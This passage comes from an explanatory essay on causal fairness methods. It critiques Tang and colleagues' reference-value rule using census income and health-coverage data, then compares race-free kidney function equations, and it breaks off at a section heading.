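Tang and colleagues call this the value instantiation rule. (Analysts who already know how a fair version of a module would work can put that version in directly, but they rarely know this.)

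Suppose a critic blames employers for giving women less experience and lower pay, and therefore objects to the links from sex to experience and from sex to income. The reference value on both links is "man", and in the data women average 9 years of experience and men 11. An unmarried woman with 8 years of experience applies for a loan. The link from sex to marital status is neutral, so she still counts as unmarried. The experience module receives "man" and predicts 11 years. The income module receives "man", "unmarried" and the recomputed 11 years, and predicts 20 + 4 + 0 + 11 = 35, compared with the ordinary prediction of 28 for her.

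A reference value is set for each link, not for each variable. The woman in the example counts as a man on two links and as a woman on the link to marital status. One variable can even have different reference values on different links. If marriage raised predicted income directly but lowered predicted education, the best values might be "married" on the link to income and "single" on the link to education. These values don't conflict, even though nobody is both married and single, because each module receives only one of them.

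*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) works out the mathematics of such substitutions, which it calls edge interventions. It illustrates them with a nicotine-free cigarette. If smoking harms the heart and blood vessels only through nicotine, someone who switches to these cigarettes counts as a nonsmoker on the link to heart disease and as a smoker on every other link.

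### Choosing the values

Let r stand for a complete set of reference values, one for each objectionable link, and let Ŷ(r) be the prediction a person gets under that set. If a higher prediction is better for the person, Tang and colleagues choose

r* = the r that maximizes the average of Ŷ(r) among the least advantaged people.

Someone has to specify beforehand who the least advantaged people are. They could be women, or a narrower group such as people on low incomes who have a disability. The objective is an average over the group, so it favors predictions of 0.9 and 0.2 for two members over 0.5 for each. Maximin applied to individuals would favor 0.5 for each.

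Suppose women are the least advantaged group, 15 percent of them are married, and a model has learned these chances of approval (the numbers are invented).

| | Single | Married |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Woman | 0.15 | 0.50 |

If only the link from sex to approval is objectionable, marital status keeps its recorded value. Women's average chance is then

scored as women: 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.2025

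scored as men: 0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.2375.

The method therefore scores everyone as male. Single women gain 0.05 and married women lose 0.05, but most women in the example are single, so women gain on average. If more than half of them were married, the method would score everyone as female.

If the link from marital status to approval is objectionable too, there are four possible sets of reference values. The method scores everyone as a married woman, because that set gives the highest chance of approval, 0.50. The chance rises by 0.35 for single women, 0.30 for single men and 0.05 for married men, and stays the same for married women. So the best reference value can come from the group that usually does worse. Being a woman lowers the chance of approval for single people but raises it for married people, so "woman" is the better value once everyone counts as married. Tang and colleagues'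 method picks the same pair of values on census data.

However, the 0.50 comes from the smallest group in this example. If the records covered 200 women, only 30 would be married, and the standard error of the 0.50 would be about 0.09. The advantage over married men is only 0.05, so it could easily be due to chance. A search for the highest prediction tends to find predictions that are too high by chance. It can also produce unrealistic combinations of values, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience, for which the model's prediction is little better than a guess.

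Trying every set works for two links with two values each, but ten such links have 1,024 sets, and a numerical variable such as age multiplies that number. Tang and colleagues therefore use simulated annealing, a method that starts from one set and repeatedly tries a random change. The search keeps a change that improves the result and, according to documentation from the software company MathWorks, keeps one that worsens it with some probability. A number called the temperature controls how often this happens. According to Estima, which makes statistical software, a high temperature lets through quite a few bad moves, so the search ranges widely, and it narrows to small local changes as the temperature falls.

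Accepting bad moves is useful when the values interact. Suppose the chance for married men were 0.18 instead of 0.45, and the search started from "man, single" at 0.20. Changing only the sex gives 0.15, and changing only the marital status gives 0.18. A search that accepted only improvements would never reach "woman, married" at 0.50. In a common version of annealing, the probability of accepting a drop of d at temperature T is e^(−d/T), so the search would accept the drop from 0.20 to 0.18 about 82 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and about 2 percent at 0.005.

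A search of limited length may still miss the best set of reference values, so in practice the "greatest benefit" is the greatest the search found. The search takes little computation because each trial reruns the fitted modules without refitting them. In Tang and colleagues' illustration with 1,024 variables, one run took about 7.67 million arithmetic steps, the same as an ordinary neural network of similar size.

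### When the chosen values affect who is approved

Higher predictions for the least advantaged do not necessarily mean more approvals for them. Suppose the score is a sum,

S = N + g₁(r₁) + g₂(r₂),

where N is the total of a person's neutral terms and each g is the contribution of one objectionable link. For two applicants i and j,

Sᵢ − Sⱼ = Nᵢ − Nⱼ.

Whatever reference values the lender chooses, every applicant's score shifts by the same amount, so the order of the applicants stays the same.

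The earlier income formula is a sum of this kind. It starts at 20 and adds 4 for a man, 6 for a married person, and 1 for each year of experience. Suppose the links from sex and marital status to income are both objectionable, and a lender ranks three applicants by predicted income.

| Applicant | Experience | Original score | All "woman, unmarried" | All "man, married" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarried woman | 12 | 32 | 32 | 42 |
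| Unmarried man | 9 | 33 | 29 | 39 |
| Married woman | 8 | 34 | 28 | 38 |

If the lender can make only one loan, the married woman gets it under the original scores. Under either set of reference values, it goes to the unmarried woman, who has the most experience. The result changes because the lender stopped using each person's own sex and marital status, regardless of which values replaced them. In an additive model with a fixed number of places, requiring the values to benefit the least advantaged therefore doesn't affect who gets a place. The same is true if the lender converts the total into a probability, because the applicants stay in the same order.

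The method maximizes g₁ and g₂ separately, so it chooses the same reference values whether the least advantaged are women, men, or any other group. If a contribution rises steadily with a number such as age, the best reference value is the highest age the lender allows.

The choice of values does matter if the lender uses a fixed cutoff. At a cutoff of 35, the lender approves nobody under "woman, unmarried" and all three applicants under "man, married". A fixed cutoff suits a benefit that is available to everyone who qualifies, but it is misleading for a scarce one. The high threshold in Tang and colleagues' simulations represents scarcity only as long as the scores stay on the same scale. If a lender adds 10 to every score but has no more money to lend, it has to raise its cutoff by 10, and it approves the same applicants as before.

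The values also matter if an objectionable link interacts with a neutral one, because they can then work against the people they are supposed to help. In the earlier case, a year of experience adds 1 for a woman and 2 for a man. Suppose also that each test point adds 1 for anyone, and that a woman has 1 year of experience and 2 test points, while a man has 2.5 years and no test points.

| Applicant | Everyone scored as a woman | Everyone scored as a man |
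|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3 | 4 |
| Man | 2.5 | 5 |

If women are the least advantaged group, the method chooses "man" as the reference value, because this raises the woman's score from 3 to 4. But if only one place is available, the man gets it, whereas the woman would have got it if the method had chosen "woman". When places are limited, the method should therefore maximize the number of places that go to the least advantaged, rather than their average score. Simulated annealing could handle this objective just as well, since it only needs to compare results.

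### What the rule does to a person's own record

The experience module outputs 11 for every applicant, including the woman with 8 years of experience, because its only input is sex and the rule enters "man" for all of them. The table compares this with a version that keeps each person's individual differences. All three applicants are unmarried.

| Applicant | Recorded experience | Ordinary prediction | Rule as described | Individual part kept |
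|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 8 | 28 | 35 | 34 |
| Woman | 17 | 37 | 35 | 43 |
| Man | 17 | 41 | 35 | 41 |

Under the rule as described, the woman with 17 years of experience gets a lower prediction than before, although the reference values were meant to help women. The man's prediction falls by 6, even though "man" is already in his record and the substitution should have changed nothing for him. The coefficient on experience is still 1, but the rule treats everyone as having 11 years, so experience, a neutral fact, no longer affects anyone's prediction. That counts against the repair if repairs are judged by how predictions respond to neutral facts.

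As written, Tang and colleagues' rule replaces a person's record with a prediction from its causes. The last step of their algorithm returns the output of the fitted module, and their worked example does the same. The equations that recompute the variables in that example leave out the noise terms used to generate the data, which stand for everything individual about a person. Their wording does allow a more charitable reading, because they give an input downstream of a reference value the value it "would have taken". Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen define edge interventions in nearly the same words, and they mean what would have happened to that same individual, including whatever the model cannot explain.

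This happens only when an objectionable link leads to a variable in the middle of the graph. In the approval example, both objectionable links led directly to the outcome, so the rule recomputed nothing.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) keeps the individual part in the counterfactual, as in the earlier calculation of what an unmarried woman would have earned as a man. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) works through the simplest case, where the individual part is an error term added to each equation. The woman with 8 years of experience has 1 year less than the average woman, so her error term is −1. As a man she would have had 11 − 1 = 10 years, and her predicted income would be 34.

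The individual part of a feature, which group membership does not predict, may be the only useful part. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer knows which drivers have red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. If the insurer subtracts the preference associated with race, the remainder is evidence of aggressive driving. If it instead replaced each driver's actual car color with a prediction based on race, it would lose that evidence.

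Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, make the same criticism of the averaging in Nabi and Shpitser's method. Using the same five-variable model as Tang and colleagues, they estimate each person's error terms, remove the unfair influence of sex on marital status, and add the error terms back. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) describes the general method, which predicts from "corrected versions" of the facts that were unfairly influenced and from the other facts unchanged.

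On census income data, Nabi and Shpitser's method reduced accuracy from 82 to 72 percent. Chiappa and Gillam's method reached about 80 percent, but its accuracy fell to 74 percent, no better than a dummy classifier, when they trained the model for longer.

Keeping the error terms also keeps the model's mistakes, which end up in those terms. Suppose discrimination takes 4 years of experience from women over 40 and none from younger women, while the model assumes that every woman loses 2. The correction gives an older woman 2 years back, but the other 2 stay in her error term as if they were a fact about her. Chiappa and Gillam found this problem in a simulation and dealt with it by penalizing any dependence between sex and the hidden terms.

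Data also cannot confirm how much experience a particular woman would have had as a man. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) repeats a warning from the original work on counterfactual fairness that counterfactual models are conjectures beyond their testable implications. A lender using Tang and colleagues' rule therefore has to choose between a method that discards a person's record and one that relies on untestable assumptions about that person. For a fact as informative as work experience, relying on the assumptions seems better than discarding the record, at least if the lender checks whether the error terms still differ by sex.

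### Changing the person or changing the link

Tang and colleagues say that earlier causal methods consider what would happen if a variable had a different value, for example if a woman were a man. They instead consider what would happen if a link between variables worked differently. For example, men are taller than women on average, which Tang and colleagues treat as a neutral fact. If employers prefer tall people for no good reason, the objectionable link runs from height to income. Imagining a short woman as a man would make her taller and hide the problem, and it would do nothing for a short man. A reference value on the link from height to income gives both of them the same height when their income is determined, which is the only step where height does harm.

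The two questions can also have different answers for the same decision. In the approval example where only the sex link is objectionable, a single woman gets 0.20. If she would have been married had she been a man, then as a man she would have got 0.45, so the decision is not counterfactually fair. Tang and colleagues would accept it, because nobody in that version objects to the effect of marriage.

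Tang and colleagues also wait until the search to choose their values, whereas other methods usually decide on the comparison beforehand, by switching "female" to "male". They add that their question makes it easier to define the least advantaged narrowly, since nobody has to estimate the causal effect of belonging to the group.

Technically, the contrast is smaller than it sounds, and Tang and colleagues concede that their rule is an intervention on a variable, restricted to one link. Entering "man" for everyone stops the module from depending on sex, so the link does work differently, but only in a way it already works for some people. If the fair chance of approval for a single person were 0.18, the rule could not produce it, because entering "man" gives 0.20 and entering "woman" gives 0.15. Chiappa and Gillam had this problem when they altered Berkeley admissions data to favor men and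 discriminate against women. Because the bias affected both sexes, they could not use either as the baseline, so they averaged over the two.

### Graphs, lists and loops

The method needs a correct causal graph. If analysts leave out the link from sex to experience, they cannot put a reference value on it, and the model uses women's recorded experience without removing any effects of discrimination. If they draw the link between marriage and education backwards, setting a reference value for marital status either changes people's education when it should not or fails to change it when it should.

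Data alone may not determine the causal graph. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) applied three procedures for inferring causal graphs to the census income data that Tang and colleagues use. Depending on the procedure, links that matter for fairness appeared, disappeared or remained unresolved. Zanna and colleagues recommend that organizations record such disagreements and give a fairness claim no more weight than the evidence for its graph supports. For reference values, this would mean running the search on each plausible graph. If the search selects "married" on one graph and "single" on another, the lender has no good basis for telling applicants that either value benefits the least advantaged.

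The method also needs an agreed list of objectionable links. Data cannot supply this list because, as Zanna and colleagues point out, education can be seen as either a legitimate qualification or a sign of accumulated disadvantage. Ten disputed links allow 1,024 different lists, and each may lead to different reference values. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be effective if nobody can say which links are objectionable, or if the data contain too few variables.

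Finally, the graph must not contain loops, because the rule works from causes to effects and assumes that changing one module leaves the others unchanged. If income affects whether people marry and marriage affects what they earn, neither module can come first. Lending can also create a loop when a refused loan lowers a person's later income and the bank uses that income to decide on the next application. Tang and colleagues leave such cases to future research.

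## Testing the rule on income and health-coverage data

Tang and colleagues presented their rule in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with tests on two public data sets built from American census surveys. Neither data set records loans, job offers or other decisions. The tests treat a favorable prediction as if it were an approval.

UCI Adult, released in 1996, is a standard data set for comparing prediction methods. Each record describes one person, and the task is to predict whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. Tang and colleagues fitted their models to 32,561 records and tested them on another 16,281. They count a predicted income above $50,000 as an approval and name women as the least advantaged group.

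The causal graph comes from earlier work by Nabi and Shpitser and by Chiappa. Sex, age and native country affect marital status. All four affect education, and all five affect a group of work variables (occupation, type of employer and weekly hours). Income comes last. The graph leaves out race, so an analyst who objects to the effect of race on income has no link to assign a reference value to.

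### Adding links one at a time

Tang and colleagues ran the search on four lists of objectionable links, each with one more link than the last. The table shows the percentage-point change in approval rates compared with an ordinary model. High earners are people who actually earned more than $50,000, and low earners are everyone else.

| Objectionable links | Values for everyone | Actual income | Women | Men | Women's rise minus men's |
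|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | man | low | +0.59 | +0.08 | 0.51 |
| | | high | +2.86 | 0 | 2.86 |
| Also marital status → income | woman, married | low | +38.70 | +32.33 | 6.37 |
| | | high | +44.94 | +26.93 | 18.01 |
| Also marital status → work | woman, married, married | low | +39.11 | +32.77 | 6.34 |
| | | high | +44.16 | +27.14 | 17.02 |
| Also marital status → education | man, married, married, single | low | +48.28 | +46.27 | 2.01 |
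| | | high | +42.60 | +29.78 | 12.82 |

Replacing only the link from sex to income changes little. It should not affect men, because their sex is already recorded as "man", so the rise of 0.08 for low-earning men must have another cause, such as a small difference between two fitted models.

The large rises begin when "married" is used as the reference value on the link from marital status to income. At the same point, the best value for sex switches from "man" to "woman", and it switches back once education is added to the list. Tang and colleagues conclude that treating women as men is not always the way to remove discrimination. They do not report how much better "woman" did than "man". Since changing the sex value alone moved women's approval rates by less than 3 points, most of the later rise probably comes from "married".

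Women gained more than men in every row. The gap between the sexes narrowed if men had started ahead by more than half the difference in gains. With two links replaced, high-earning women gained 18.01 points more than high-earning men, so their gap narrowed if men had led by more than about 9 points. This difference in gains rose sharply when the second link was replaced but did not grow after that. Among low earners, it was 6.37 points with two links replaced and 2.01 with four.

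### Who gets the new approvals

A rise among low earners means that the model wrongly predicts an income above $50,000 for more people who earned less. Replacing two links makes this mistake 38.70 points more common among low-earning women and 32.33 points more common among low-earning men.

Tang and colleagues don't report overall accuracy, but we can estimate how it changes because about three quarters of the people in the data are low earners. Replacing two links lowers the share of correct predictions by 32 to 39 percentage points among low earners and raises it by 27 to 45 points among high earners, so overall accuracy drops by 13 to 22 points. An uncorrected model that Chiappa and Gillam fitted to the same variables was right about 83 percent of the time. From there, the two replacements would reduce accuracy to 60 to 70 percent, which is lower than the roughly 75 percent from predicting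 a low income for everybody. Replacing only the link from sex to income would change accuracy by less than a point.

Accuracy may be the wrong test, because the recorded incomes come from the process that the rule is meant to repair, so a fair prediction ought to differ from some of them. But this doesn't explain why the predictions should rise so much. If employers stopped considering marital status, single people's pay might rise, married people's pay might fall, or both. Entering "single" for everyone would also make marital status irrelevant, but would presumably lower many predictions. The search enters "married" because that gives women the highest predictions on average. So the 32-point rise for low-earning men depends on the choice of "married" as well as on the removal of an unfair influence.

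The tests also keep the cutoff fixed, however many people pass it. With two links replaced, every group in the table gains at least 26.93 percentage points, or more than 4,380 new approvals among the 16,281 test records. Those records contain only about 4,000 high earners. A lender with a fixed budget would have to raise the cutoff, and the published rates do not show how many women would still be above it. Even if a lender had unlimited money, approving a loan meant for someone who earns $50,000 would not necessarily help a person who earns $30,000.

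The replacements also affect how well the model distinguishes high earners from low earners. With two links replaced, approvals rise 6.24 points more for high-earning women than for low-earning women, so the model separates them better. The ordinary model probably turned down many high-earning women because they were single. Among men, the separation worsens by 5.40 points. With four links replaced, it worsens by 5.68 points for women and 16.49 for men.

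The result for four links makes sense because the rule discards people's recorded education and work, as it discarded experience in the earlier example. It does this even though nobody listed the links from education and work to income as objectionable. Of the recorded facts, only sex, age and native country still affect the prediction, so two American women of 45 get the same prediction even if one is a surgeon who works 60 hours a week and the other left school at 16 and works part-time.

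### A method that lowered approval rates

On the same data, Tang and colleagues also ran Chiappa's 2019 version of the path-specific method that corrects unfairly influenced facts. It produced lower approval rates than the ordinary model. The rate for low-earning women, already very low, fell further. Tang and colleagues describe this as a worse state of affairs and contrast it with the increases under their own rule.

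However, approving fewer low earners also means making fewer mistakes. The two methods also address different objections. Chiappa and Gillam object to the influence of sex on income, both directly and through marital status. They set sex to "man" along the links from sex to income and from sex to marital status, and married people can still benefit from being married. None of the four lists in the table includes the link from sex to marital status. The longest list blocks the same routes by replacing marital status everywhere it has an effect, which also removes every difference between married and single men. A proper comparison would require using the same list of objections for both methods.

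Part of the fall in approvals may have a technical cause, because Chiappa's method loses some information when it rebuilds a record from its hidden terms. Men need no correction, since "man" is the baseline. But when Chiappa and Gillam corrected men as well as women, accuracy fell from 80.87 percent to 79.41 after 15,000 training steps, and from 76.44 percent to 73.98 after 20,000. The reconstruction itself made the men's records less accurate. As a model loses information about individuals, its predictions move toward a low income for everyone, because most people in the data are low earners. This would lower approval rates for both sexes, regardless of the merits of the fairness criterion.

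### Three states with different values

Folktables is a newer collection of prediction tasks based on census surveys. Its creators meant it to replace Adult, according to *Adult Census Dataset*, a documentation page for the open-source fairness library Fairlearn. Tang and colleagues chose the task of predicting whether a person has public health coverage. They used 2021 survey records of people under 65 with incomes of at most $30,000. They trained on 99,840 records from California, 50,134 from Florida and 48,212 from New York, and tested on about a third as many from each state.

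The least advantaged group consists of people with a disability or with difficulties in vision, hearing or cognition. All three states have the same causal graph and the same nine objectionable links, but the search produced different values.

| Objectionable link | California | Florida | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | man | woman | man |
| Race → income | some other race alone | white | white |
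| Marital status → income | married | separated | divorced |
| Marital status → schooling | never married | separated | married |
| Schooling → public coverage | grade 5 | grade 7 | grade 5 |
| Disability → employment | with | with | without |
| Vision difficulty → employment | without | with | with |
| Hearing difficulty → employment | without | without | without |
| Cognitive difficulty → employment | with | with | with |

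Only the values for hearing and cognitive difficulty are the same in all three states. Tang and colleagues take the differences to mean that states may need different reference values to satisfy procedural fairness. This could be true, because states run their own public insurance programs under different rules. But the results list the winning values without the predicted coverage each set achieves, so we can't tell whether "man" beats "woman" in California by 10 percentage points or by a hundredth of a point.

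The margins are likely to be small. Sex and race have objectionable links only to income in this graph, and nobody in the data earns more than $30,000, so these links can't change predicted income by much. Few adults in these states ended their schooling at grade 5 or 7, so the difference between the two is hard to estimate. If less schooling steadily raised predicted coverage, the best value would be no schooling. Nine links give more than 512 combinations, so the search can easily stop at one of several sets that are about equally good.

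A simple check would be to score Florida's 16,712 test records with California's values. If predicted coverage for people with disabilities barely changed, the differences between the two columns would mean little. Rerunning each search from several starting points would also show how stable the values are.

New York's values are also inconsistent. They give the employment module "without" for disability but "with" for vision and cognitive difficulty. The Census Bureau counts anyone with either difficulty as having a disability, so no real record combines these values. The model therefore had no such examples in training, and its prediction is unreliable.

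### Hearing and cognitive difficulty

Only two of the values the search chose were the same in every state, "without" for hearing difficulty and "with" for cognitive difficulty. Tang and colleagues infer from these that the process behind public coverage discriminates more severely against people with hearing difficulties and is more lenient toward people with cognitive difficulties.

Chance could produce this much agreement. Suppose none of the four disability values affected predicted coverage, and the search in effect set each one by coin toss. Each link would then have the same value in all three states one time in four, and at least two of the four links would agree across the states about 26 percent of the time.

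Even if the pattern is real, it could mean the opposite. The objectionable links run from each difficulty to employment, and people without a job may be more likely to have public coverage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of people without a job have it and 30 percent of people with a job. If half of the people with neither difficulty have jobs, 45 percent of them have public coverage. Now suppose that employers turn away most people with cognitive difficulties, so that only 20 percent have jobs. Their coverage is then

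0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 percent.

The search would choose "with cognitive difficulty" because employers discriminate so heavily. If 52 percent of people with hearing difficulties had jobs, slightly more than average, their coverage would be 44.4 percent, and the search would choose "without hearing difficulty". These are the values in the table, but in this example employers treat people with cognitive difficulties far worse. To choose between the two readings, we would need to know how each difficulty affects predicted employment and how employment affects predicted coverage.

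### What the data leave out

It is also unclear that a higher prediction benefits anyone in the Folktables test. The data record whether a person has public coverage, not the result of an application. A person without public coverage may have insurance from an employer, may never have applied, or may have had an application refused. Only someone who was refused might have a complaint about a decision.

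With data like these, researchers can check that the rule works on tens of thousands of records and find that the best values are not always the obvious ones. To learn whether women or people with disabilities would benefit, they would need records of applications, a limit on the number of approvals, and information about what happened to people afterward. The German Credit data, which Chiappa and Gillam also used, are somewhat closer to this because they cover 1,000 loan applicants classified as good or bad risks. The correction removed the direct effect of sex and its effect through savings, checking account and housing. After the longest training run, accuracy was 76 percent both with and without the correction.

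The census data can't confirm the causal graphs either. Zanna and colleagues' procedures produced different links for Adult, and the cap on income in Folktables is a further problem because income is a variable in the graph. Suppose that schooling and good health both raise income but are unrelated in the population as a whole. Among people who earn less than $30,000, those with more schooling will tend to be in worse health, since otherwise many of them would earn more. In a model fitted only to low earners, this pattern can look like an effect of schooling on health.

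Tang, Spirtes and Zhang, who helped develop the rule, have since criticized both data sets for a different omission. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2026) points out that Adult contains no addresses and that Folktables drops them from every task except one about travel times. As a result, researchers can compare women with men but not people in deprived neighborhoods with people in well-off ones.

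They define social determinants as conditions of a place or institution, such as school funding or pollution, that social forces shape and everyone there shares. School funding in a zip code area is a social determinant, but the zip code itself is not, because it is an administrative label rather than a condition of the area. The definition also requires that the boundaries used to calculate an average not depend on the people the average describes. The racial makeup of a zip code area therefore qualifies, but that of a historically redlined district does not, because officials drew those districts by race.

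To show how much people of the same race and sex can differ, Tang, London and colleagues compared the incomes of African American women in different parts of California in 2023. The median was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. This does not show that living in a deprived area lowers a woman's income. People with little money often have to live in cheaper areas, and the deprivation index ranks areas by socioeconomic disadvantage, so low incomes partly determine which areas count as deprived.

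The medical example from Tang, London and colleagues avoids this second problem. In one health care system, white women in the poorer areas had their first breast cancer screening more than three years later on average than white women in the richer areas, although the same screening guideline applied everywhere. The median difference was nearly five years. The researchers attribute the delay to barriers such as poor transport and access to care, but do not claim to have proved the cause.

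These findings suggest that "women" was too broad a definition of the least advantaged in the Adult test. If the data included neighborhoods, the reference-value rule could handle a narrower group, such as women in deprived areas, and a link from school funding to income. But residents' incomes also affect how well off a neighborhood is, and the rule can't handle that loop. A lender that enters "well-funded school" for every applicant may also raise their scores without giving any school more money.

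Tang, London and colleagues argue that researchers should measure such injustices before trying to correct them. One measure they propose is Social Determinant Parity, which compares people's outcomes across levels of area deprivation or access to services. Like equal selection rates, it tests outcomes, but it compares places instead of sexes or races.

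## Kidney function: dropping the race term or refitting the equation

American kidney medicine has both decisions to study and a better measurement to check predictions against, which the census data lacked. For years its standard equation raised the estimated kidney function of every Black patient, and the estimate helped determine when a patient could start waiting for a transplant. In 2021 researchers compared two ways of removing race from the equation: giving everyone the same reference value and refitting the equation. They checked both against direct measurements of kidney function.

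### What the equation estimates

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter, in milliliters per minute for a standard body size. A GFR under 60 for three months or more indicates chronic kidney disease, and a GFR under 30 indicates that the disease is advanced. Hospitals can measure GFR by injecting a substance and tracking how fast the kidneys clear it, but this takes time, so laboratories usually estimate it from a blood test for creatinine. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove, so a high level suggests they are filtering poorly.

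People with equally good kidneys can have different creatinine levels, and the equation tries to correct for this. The version that researchers published in 2009, and that guidelines later recommended, uses age, sex and race. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the formula in *Determination of the best method to estimate glomerular filtration rate* comes to

estimate = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black.

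For a Black man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.5, the equation gives 19.2 without the race term and 22.3 with it. In the United States, patients can start accruing waiting time for a transplant at an estimate of about 20 or below. With the race term, this man's time does not start, although it could for a white man with the same age and blood test. He qualifies only when his creatinine reaches 3.8, compared with 3.4 for the white man.

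The multiplier came from studies in which Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. Researchers used to attribute this to greater muscle mass, an explanation that *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) calls a misconception without evidence. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (Hsu, Yang and Parikh, 2021) looked for factors that could replace race in the equation. According to Kaiser Permanente (2021), the study found creatinine 10.7 percent higher in Black patients of the same age, sex and measured function, and accounting for muscle mass and many other factors did not remove the difference. This result would justify a multiplier of about 1.13 (1.107 raised to the power 1.209), somewhat less than the equation's 1.159. Genes may explain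 part of the difference. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links higher creatinine to variants of a gene that helps the body make creatine, which muscle turns into creatinine.

The race term therefore differs from the direct link from sex to income in the earlier examples. Kidney function affects creatinine, and the equation uses creatinine to estimate kidney function. The multiplier corrects for an average difference in creatinine between two groups at the same level of kidney function, and does not represent an effect of race on the kidneys.

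Critics still had good reasons to object to the race multiplier. Race is a social category, and the equation divides everyone into Black and non-Black, ignoring the variety within both groups. A man with one Black parent gets a kidney function estimate of 19 or 22 depending on which race is recorded for him. If the multiplier is too large for a particular Black patient, it makes that patient's disease look milder than it is.

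### Two equations without race

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) tested two ways to remove race from the equation in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The first drops the race multiplier and keeps every other coefficient, so Black patients get the value for non-Black patients. This is a substitution with "non-Black" as the reference value, and some American hospitals had already adopted it. The second refits the equation to the same data without race. This changed all the coefficients, as a comparison with the refitted formula in *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* shows. The estimates in the table are for a man of 50 with creatinine of 3.5.

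| | 2009 equation | Substitution | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 141 | 141 | 142 |
| Power of creatinine (above 0.9 for men) | −1.209 | −1.209 | −1.200 |
| Factor for each year of age | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.9938 |
| Factor for women | 1.018 | 1.018 | 1.012 |
| Factor for Black patients | 1.159 | none | none |
| Estimate if he is Black | 22.3 | 19.2 | 20.4 |
| Estimate if he is not | 19.2 | 19.2 | 20.4 |

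For the validation, Inker and colleagues used data from 4,050 other people with directly measured GFR, 579 of whom were Black. The next table gives the median error in each group.

| | Black participants | Everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Substitution | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Refit | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

(The last gap is 7.6 rather than 7.5 because of rounding.)

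Both replacements more than doubled the gap, and choosing one over the other could not have made it smaller. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient have the same age, sex and creatinine, but their true values are 64 and 56, respectively. Any equation without race gives them the same estimate. An estimate of 56 is 8 too low for the Black patient and correct for the white patient. An estimate of 60 is 4 too low for the Black patient and 4 too high for the white patient, so the gap is still 8. Inker and colleagues confirmed this by varying the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from 0 to 100 percent, which changed the error in each group but left the gap the same.

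These errors are modest compared with the test's ordinary imprecision. Under all three equations, at least 85 percent of the estimates in each group were within 30 percent of the measured value. The old equation's error of 3.7 is also uncertain. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for differences between methods of measuring GFR, the old equation's estimates were unbiased for Black participants and too low for the others, with the same gap between the groups. It is therefore hard to be sure of Obayemi and colleagues' claim that the multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were.

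The validation also included few people near the transplant cutoff. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, and the average for the Black group was 84. An error of 7.1 is about 8 percent of that average. At a GFR of 20, an 8 percent error would be less than 2, which is still enough to put a patient on the other side of the cutoff.

### Why the weight of age changed

The refit also changed the age coefficient, though nobody had complained about age. The new equation lowers the estimate by less for each year of life than the old one did, probably because of who took part in the studies. Black participants made up 14 percent of the people under 40 in the fitting data and 42 percent of those between 40 and 65. With race in the equation, the race term could account for their higher creatinine. Without it, older participants seemed to have better kidney function than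 their creatinine suggested, and the age coefficient changed to account for some of the difference. The factor for women probably fell for a similar reason, since women made up a smaller share of the Black participants than of the others.

Refitting the equation slightly changed how age counts toward a place on the transplant list, because of the age mix in ten research studies. Under the old equation, a non-Black man reaches an estimate of 20 at a creatinine of 3.80 if he is 30 and 3.01 if he is 70. Under the refit, the figures are 3.95 and 3.21, so the younger man's creatinine has to rise by another 4 percent and the older man's by another 6 percent. Tang and colleagues prohibit altering neutral links to prevent changes like this one.

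Inker and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the refit "may be more equitable" than substitution, because it averages the differences across all patients. Substitution leaves other patients' estimates unchanged, so all the error added by removing race falls on Black patients, who already have a disproportionate share of kidney failure. The larger of the two group errors is 3.9 under the refit and 7.1 under substitution, which is a strong argument for the refit for anyone who cares most about the group with the worst estimates.

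But sharing the error doesn't require new coefficients for age and sex. A laboratory could keep the 2009 equation and multiply everyone's estimate by the same number between 1 and 1.159. Black participants made up 31.5 percent of the fitting data, and weighting by that share gives a multiplier of 1.159 to the power 0.315, or 1.048. With that multiplier, the man of 50 gets 20.1, close to the refit's 20.4, and age counts for exactly as much as before. Inker and colleagues did not test such an equation. It would presumably be a little less accurate than the refit on the original studies, since the refit is the best race-free fit to them. Their argument about fairness supports a reference value between "Black" and "non-Black", and changing the age coefficient does not strengthen that argument.

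The refitted equation's split of the error between Black patients and others also depends on who was in the data. With fewer Black participants, the result would have been closer to that of dropping the race term, which leaves most of the error with Black patients. Inker and colleagues conclude that such data sets need diverse populations. A committee could choose the split openly by multiplying every patient's estimate by the same number.

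### The national decision

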